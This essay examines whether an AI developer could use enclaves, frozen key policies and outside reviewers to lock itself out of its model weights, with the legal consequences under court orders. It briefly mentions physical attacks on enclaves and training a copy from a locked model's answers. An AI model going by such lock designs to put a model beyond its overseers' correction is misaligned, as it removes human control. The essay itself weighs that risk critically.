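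Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) included an early sketch of Schoen's remedy, Owner Override. It would let an owner who was physically at the machine, but not a virus or a remote hacker, make the chip sign a report containing measurements of her choice. Outsiders would still learn if someone had altered the computer without the owner's knowledge, but not if she had altered it herself. In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen reported that the companies involved had so far resisted the idea.

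Schoen accepted that, with the override, nobody could send data to an untrusted person's computer and control what that person did with it. A hospital needs that control when it sends patient records to a cloud company's machine. If the cloud company could make its processors sign false measurements, it could pretend to run the hospital's program while running its own. Confidential computing therefore works only because the machine's owner has no override. Singh, Cobbe and colleagues note in *Enclaves in the Clouds* that the early schemes put controls on users' own computers, whereas cloud enclaves put them on the provider's.

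The developer still has something close to an override. It can change R, the list of measurements that its KMS accepts, although it cannot falsify a measurement.

Stanford CIS (2004) discussed a compromise with an exception of this kind. A bank's customer could present a false report about her software, but the true measurements would survive in encrypted form. If she later sued the bank over a loss, the court could have them decrypted with the chipmaker's help. The exception was meant for courts and relied on the chipmaker's ability to carry out their orders.

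### Weights that nobody can copy

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give two ways to keep a model's weights even from the developer that trained it.

One option is for the developer to train the model on ordinary machines with the best available security, encrypt the weights, and immediately destroy the unencrypted version. This is cheap, but it works only if the developer finds every copy. A long training run saves snapshots so that it can resume after a failure, and each late snapshot is a usable model. Research teams may have copies for testing, and backup systems may have copied the storage overnight. The developer can honestly report that it deleted every copy it found, but it can't prove to a court, or to itself, that none survived.

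The developer can instead train the model inside an enclave and encrypt the weights before they leave it. No readable file ever exists outside the enclave, so there are no copies to find and delete. Outsiders could also check the training run's attestation reports to confirm that the program had no export command, which would be much better evidence than a promise that someone had wiped the disks.

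Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not design such a system in their paper, and doing so would be difficult. Gloria Z (2026) observes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that leading models are too large for a single enclave even when only answering questions. Training one would take many enclaves that check one another and encrypt the traffic between them. Engineers could not inspect memory when a run went wrong. Every program with access to the weights, including those that save snapshots or test the model, would need approval in advance, because any of them could leak the weights.

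According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the top two security levels in the RAND report on securing weights also require the enclave to include protection against physical attack. TEE.fail showed that recent Intel and AMD servers do not meet this requirement. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society to rank the work that AI security most needs. It ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth, listing both as things to build.

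### Keys that nobody can recover

A KMS inside an enclave can keep its keys from every employee, but a key that exists only in protected memory is lost when the power fails, and the weights can then no longer be decrypted. A developer will want a backup, but any backup it can open restores its access. It could instead run the same approved program in several enclaves that share the key with one another, in data centres far enough apart that they are unlikely to fail together.

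Apple accepted the risk of permanent loss in a smaller system, which lets iPhone users store their passwords with Apple in a form that Apple cannot read. Hardware security modules guard the keys. Apple says that the modules allow ten attempts to recover a user's record and then destroy the record. Apple could change that limit only by installing new firmware, which required administrative cards that Apple has destroyed. The modules delete the private key if anyone tries to alter the firmware or reach the key.

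According to CircleID's *Does Apple Cloud Key Vault Answer the Key Escrow Question* (2016), Apple put the cards through a blender. The article describes a hypothetical in which Apple had kept one copy in its chief executive's safe and given another to the director of the FBI. A court could then have ordered Apple to use the card in the safe to install firmware that allowed unlimited guesses. Without a card, Apple would have to break its own hardware, which deletes what the court wants if tampered with.

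Apple's case shows that a large company can give up a power over a service and keep the service running. It is a weaker precedent for model weights because the passwords came from users, so Apple had no earlier copy to destroy, and because the modules do one simple job that seldom needs new code. A developer also risks more if the keys are lost, since it could lose its only copy of the model, while Apple's users usually still have their passwords on their phones.

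### Policies that nobody can edit

Cloud companies already sell a version of the frozen policy. Azure's key service lets a customer mark a key's release policy as immutable, after which nobody can change it, according to Microsoft's current documentation, *az keyvault key*. Policies are mutable by default.

Freezing the policy in Azure fixes only the conditions for releasing a key to an enclave. According to the documentation, the operations that the key may perform, including decrypting data and unwrapping other keys, are a separate setting that a customer can edit. An administrator might therefore still be able to ask the service to unwrap the data key directly, and a developer would have to test this before relying on the frozen policy.

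A frozen policy that approves programs by their signer still lets the developer sign an export program later, and one that relies on a verification service leaves control with whoever configures that service.

Finally, Microsoft runs the service, so a customer that cannot change its own policy has to trust that Microsoft can't change it either. Amazon's equivalent shows why this matters. AWS's *Default key policy* warns that key administrators can give themselves permissions that the policy does not grant them. A customer might try to prevent this by giving a single user access and then deleting that user, but AWS tells customers in this position to contact its support staff, who can help them regain access. A court could therefore order a developer that had locked itself out this way to contact AWS, or order AWS directly to restore access.

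Some cloud locks bind even the provider, according to the provider. marcj (2026), in *Need to have help removing immutability lock*, asked Microsoft's support forum how to undo a lock on a backup vault after realising that its settings needed to change. The reply was that neither the account's owner nor Microsoft's support staff could remove it. The customer could lengthen how long the vault kept backups, but not shorten it. This lock prevents deletion rather than reading, so it would not keep weights secret, but it shows that a provider can sell an irreversible commitment and hold a customer to it.

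To exclude both itself and the cloud company, a developer would have to write the key-release policy into the code of a key management service that runs inside an enclave. Changing the policy would then require changing the code, so the protection would depend on who could approve new code.

### Code that needs outside approval

The simplest rule is to approve one loader permanently. A more flexible one would let the developer propose new programs but require independent reviewers to sign each of them. If a(m) is the number of reviewers who have signed the program with measurement m, and k is the number required, the release rule becomes:

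release the key ⇔ Valid(σ) ∧ Fresh(n) ∧ m ∈ R ∧ a(m) ≥ k

The set H no longer appears, because no person may decrypt directly. The developer can still add an export program to R, but the KMS will not release the key until k reviewers have signed the program.

This makes the second premise false only if the reviewers are free to refuse approval. A developer that can dismiss them, or lower k to zero, still controls the code. The rule for changing the reviewers therefore needs the same protection as the rule for approving programs, and at some point the developer has to accept a rule it cannot change.

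Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer and the cloud company could own the source code jointly. Outside reviewers with the same access to the code could recognise an export command.

They would also have to look for leaks outside the measured program. Gloria Z warns that a measurement can miss settings that change what a program does, such as feature flags and environment variables. The WhatsApp auditors found flaws of this kind. If a loader reads its output address from an unmeasured setting, the developer can change the address without changing m, so a permanent lock on m would not prevent this.

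### The Pet Rock experiment

In October 2024, developers from Nous Research and a project called Teleport/Flashbots publicly locked themselves out of a working system. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes the system, TEE_HEE, an AI agent that posted on the social network X every 30 minutes. Followers of such accounts could not tell whether a person was secretly writing the posts or deleting ones they disliked. The developers wanted to prove that they could do neither, so they gave control of the account to a program running in an Intel TDX enclave.

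They had created the accounts themselves and knew the original passwords, so the enclave had to take the accounts away from them:

1. The developers gave the enclave the password to an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options, generated a new password inside the enclave and changed the old one.
2. The program logged in to X, set another new password and linked the account to the email address it now controlled.
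3. It removed any phone number, disconnected other apps and ended every existing session, so that nobody could return through a browser that was still logged in.
4. The hardware signed an attestation report containing the name of the X account. The program could request this report only after it had taken over the account.

The agent also had a cryptocurrency wallet. The program generated the wallet's private key in the enclave and never released it. The virtual machine had no remote login. Under the four-point test, the developers had no copy of the new passwords, no key, and no way to change the rule or the code while the program ran.

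The lock on the accounts lasted seven days, after which the program printed the credentials to a log so that the developers could recover the account or pass it to another AI. A court that wanted the password during that week could have waited for the lock to expire. It could also have gone to X, which hosts the account and presumably didn't need the password.

Other parts of the agent were never protected this way. The developers could switch off the machine at any time. The language model ran outside the enclave through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to AI models, and Nous Research says it trusted OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. Someone who altered the model's answers could have changed what the agent posted without knowing its password. The evidence was also less complete than the claim of provable autonomy suggests. The post links to the source code and a measurement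 at the end, but it still has "TODO" where it should link to the attestation report and the program's image.

The developers' lack of control soon caused a problem. Phala's *Truth of AI Agent* records that the agent went live at 3:16 in the afternoon on 29 October, and that by 4:45 someone had created a cryptocurrency named after it. Nous Research and Phala, whose software ran the enclave, both had to explain that the agent's creators were not behind the currency, but they could not log in to the agent's account to say so.

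The experiment suggests that current technology can lock developers out of a newly generated secret for a short time. The enclave could make a new password because passwords are easy to replace and have no history. Model weights depend on their training history, and a developer would be much less willing to abandon a leading model than an experimental X account.

### Updates and exceptions

A developer that permanently removes its own access can no longer correct flaws in the code it approved. Suppose it approves one loader, freezes R and destroys every other way to obtain the key. Researchers then find a flaw that lets a host read the loader's memory. The developer writes a corrected version, but the KMS will release the key only to the flawed one, because nobody can change R. An attacker with the encrypted weights can run the flawed loader on his own server and exploit the flaw. The developer's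 best remaining defence may be to destroy the key, even though that means losing the model.

Firmware creates the same problem. Gloria Z argues that once a manufacturer has fixed a flaw, verifiers should immediately treat machines running older versions as insecure. A policy that names exact firmware versions would reject the repaired machines and keep accepting the vulnerable ones. Accepting any version above a certain number would admit the repaired machines, but the chipmaker would then decide what counts as newer.

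Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a well-designed loader may serve many models and need few changes, and they advise leaving out any component it doesn't need. But Gloria Z points out that running a model still requires an operating system kernel because of the GPU's driver, and drivers and kernels need regular security fixes. New generations of GPU would also need new software, so a developer with a frozen loader might have to keep ageing machines running.

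Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further to change its behaviour, is even harder to reconcile with a lock. If no approved program can fine-tune the model, the developer can't correct dangerous behaviour that users discover after release. It can add filters around the model but can't change the weights. Gloria Z considers an extreme version of such a lock, a chip with the weights built into its circuits, and judges it too rigid for an industry that replaces its models often.

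A developer could avoid each of these problems by keeping an exception to the lock, but a government could order it to use the exception:

| Power the developer keeps | Why it would want the power | What an order could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Approving new loaders alone | To repair flaws and support new hardware | A loader that exports the weights |
| Removing old loaders | To retire a vulnerable version | That the model stop running |
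| Accepting the chipmaker's newer firmware | To close security holes | Altered firmware, from the chipmaker |
| Fine-tuning inside the enclave | To correct the model's behaviour | A version without its safeguards |
| A recovery key | To survive a hardware failure | Decryption of the weights |
| Release after a fixed period | To undo a mistaken lock | The weights, once the period ends |

The exceptions differ in how much they expose to orders. A developer that can only remove loaders can obey an order to shut the model down, but not one to hand it over. The Azure backup lock is similar in that it permits changes in only one direction. A developer that can fine-tune the model inside the enclave could be ordered to change its behaviour, but this does not necessarily expose the weights, provided that the program never writes them out in readable form. Only the power to approve new loaders defeats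 the protection entirely, because the developer could be ordered to approve one that releases the weights.

A developer that wanted to make security repairs while limiting its own access would probably keep the power to remove programs but require outside approval to add them. It could also publish each proposed program some weeks before the KMS would accept it. The delay would give reviewers time to find an export command, but it would also leave known flaws open for those weeks. An emergency route for urgent repairs would solve that problem, but a government seeking data would ask the developer to use it.

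### Orders that go around the lock

If a government learned that a developer planned to give up control of its weights, it could first order the developer to hand over a snapshot halfway through training or to keep a readable copy when training ended. Training inside an enclave from the start would shorten the period in which the developer could comply with such an order, but the developer would still control the training program before the run began. Announcing the plan months in advance would reassure the public but also give the government time to act.

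After the lock, the government could direct its demand to the reviewers. If five reviewers work in one country and three signatures are enough, that country's government needs to compel only three people. A developer could choose reviewers in several countries so that no single government could compel enough of them. However, governments can cooperate, and some reviewers might sign willingly if they thought the demand was justified.

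The developer might also be able to attack its own enclaves. If it runs its own data centre, it has technicians and unlimited physical access to the machines. A court could order it to fit a circuit board to a server's memory and extract the key, using the method described in TEE.fail. The developer could raise legal objections to building such an attack, but it could not say that it had no access to the hardware. If it rented the machines from another company, that company would have the physical access instead.

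Even a perfect lock on a model's weights would not stop a government from ordering the developer to train another model, since the developer would still have its training data, its software and the staff who built the first one. Training another would be slow and expensive, and the order would resemble the demand for a new product that Rozenshtein thought hardest to justify under the Defense Production Act. It would be cheaper to ask the locked model a great many questions and train a second model on its answers. The copy would probably be worse than the original, but it might be good enough. A government that wanted only to use the locked model could demand access to the running service, which would not require changing the lock.

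### Inability that a company created for itself

American courts mainly enforce orders of this kind through civil contempt, in which fines or imprisonment continue until the person complies. Present inability to comply is a defence, because no penalty can make someone do the impossible. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *United States v. Rylander* (1983), but the person claiming inability must produce evidence of it. An attestation report showing a frozen policy and a loader with no export command would be useful evidence, although it could not show that no copy existed elsewhere.

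Courts are less sympathetic to people who made themselves unable to comply. *In re Lawrence* (2002) concerned a debtor who put about $7 million into an offshore trust roughly two months before an arbitration panel ordered him to pay about $20 million. He told the court that he could not make the trustees return the money. A federal appeals court held that impossibility is no defence for someone who created it. It also doubted that he was unable to comply, because he had kept the power to appoint new trustees. He spent more than six years in jail.

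*FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999) involved a design even closer to a key-release policy. A couple put money in a Cook Islands trust whose terms removed them as trustees if a court tried to make them bring it back. When a court tried this, the trust company removed them and refused to return the money. The couple said they could do nothing, but they had kept the power to decide whether those terms had been triggered, and the appeals court upheld the finding of contempt.

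In both cases the judges looked for a power that the person had kept, much as the four-point test does. A developer that could dismiss its reviewers or start the KMS with a new policy would probably fare no better than the debtor. A developer that had kept no such power would have a stronger case, especially if it had locked the weights to prevent theft and no dispute was expected. But the broad rule in *Lawrence* could still count against it, and it is uncertain how courts would apply that rule to encrypted weights.

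Timing also affects criminal liability. A company may ordinarily delete records under a routine policy. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court overturned an accounting firm's conviction for shredding documents and observed that businesses commonly adopt such policies partly to keep information from others, including the government. Deletion becomes riskier once a company expects an investigation, because destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not begun, is a federal crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. In civil cases, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit.

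A developer that routinely destroyed the readable copies of its weights after every training run would be in a fairly good legal position. If it first did so in the week after a minister threatened to seize the model, prosecutors would question its motive. If it did so after receiving a court order, it would be defying the court, and its inability to comply would be part of the offence.

Being unable to access data doesn't end a company's other duties either. Singh and colleagues explain that encrypted personal data often remains personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and that a cloud provider has obligations for it even if the provider has no key and doesn't know what the data is. Regulators can fine a company that fails in these duties or ban it from processing data. A developer that could not inspect or change its own model might similarly remain answerable for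 harm the model did, and a regulator could order the developer to switch it off.

### Whether a company should do it

The best reason for a developer to remove its own access is that doing so also shuts out anyone who could work through the developer. Bribing an employee or threatening her family will not produce a copy of the weights if she cannot export them. This is why Pattern Labs and Anthropic raise the idea for models whose theft would be most dangerous. A court order fails for the same reason, whether or not the developer intended that.

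A lock could also make international agreements to restrict dangerous AI more credible. Gloria Z argues that each country would suspect the others of cheating, and that physical limits are more reliable than trust. If a rival state could verify that nobody, including the developer's own government, could copy a model or remove its safeguards, that state might have less reason to race to build its own. The rival would have to trust the hardware, however, and Gloria Z regards the difficulty of auditing chips as the biggest obstacle.

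Opponents of such designs can reply that a company has no right to decide which laws can be enforced against it. Apple's destruction of its cards protects its users' passwords, whereas a lock on weights protects the developer's own property. People harmed by the model may need evidence from it. A government may face a legitimate emergency, and a legislature that dislikes how officials use their powers can change the law but not a frozen policy. A company with enough money to build such a lock could give itself a protection that ordinary businesses and citizens don't have.

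Another objection concerns safety. Singh and colleagues note that an enclave protects whatever runs inside it, including malicious code, so it can make a bad program harder to deal with. It would also protect a model that turned out to be dangerous, and the developer, which understands the model best, could not examine or repair it.

A narrower lock would address much of this. The reviewers could approve programs that let the developer fine-tune the model and let a court's expert test it, but refuse any program that released the weights. The developer could still stop the model. A court could obtain evidence about how the model behaved, and a regulator could have it corrected or shut down. Neither could obtain a copy, but withholding one seems reasonable for a model whose theft could cause a catastrophe. For an ordinary commercial model, the risk of losing it to a failed machine or an unrepaired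 flaw is probably greater than the risk of being ordered to surrender it.
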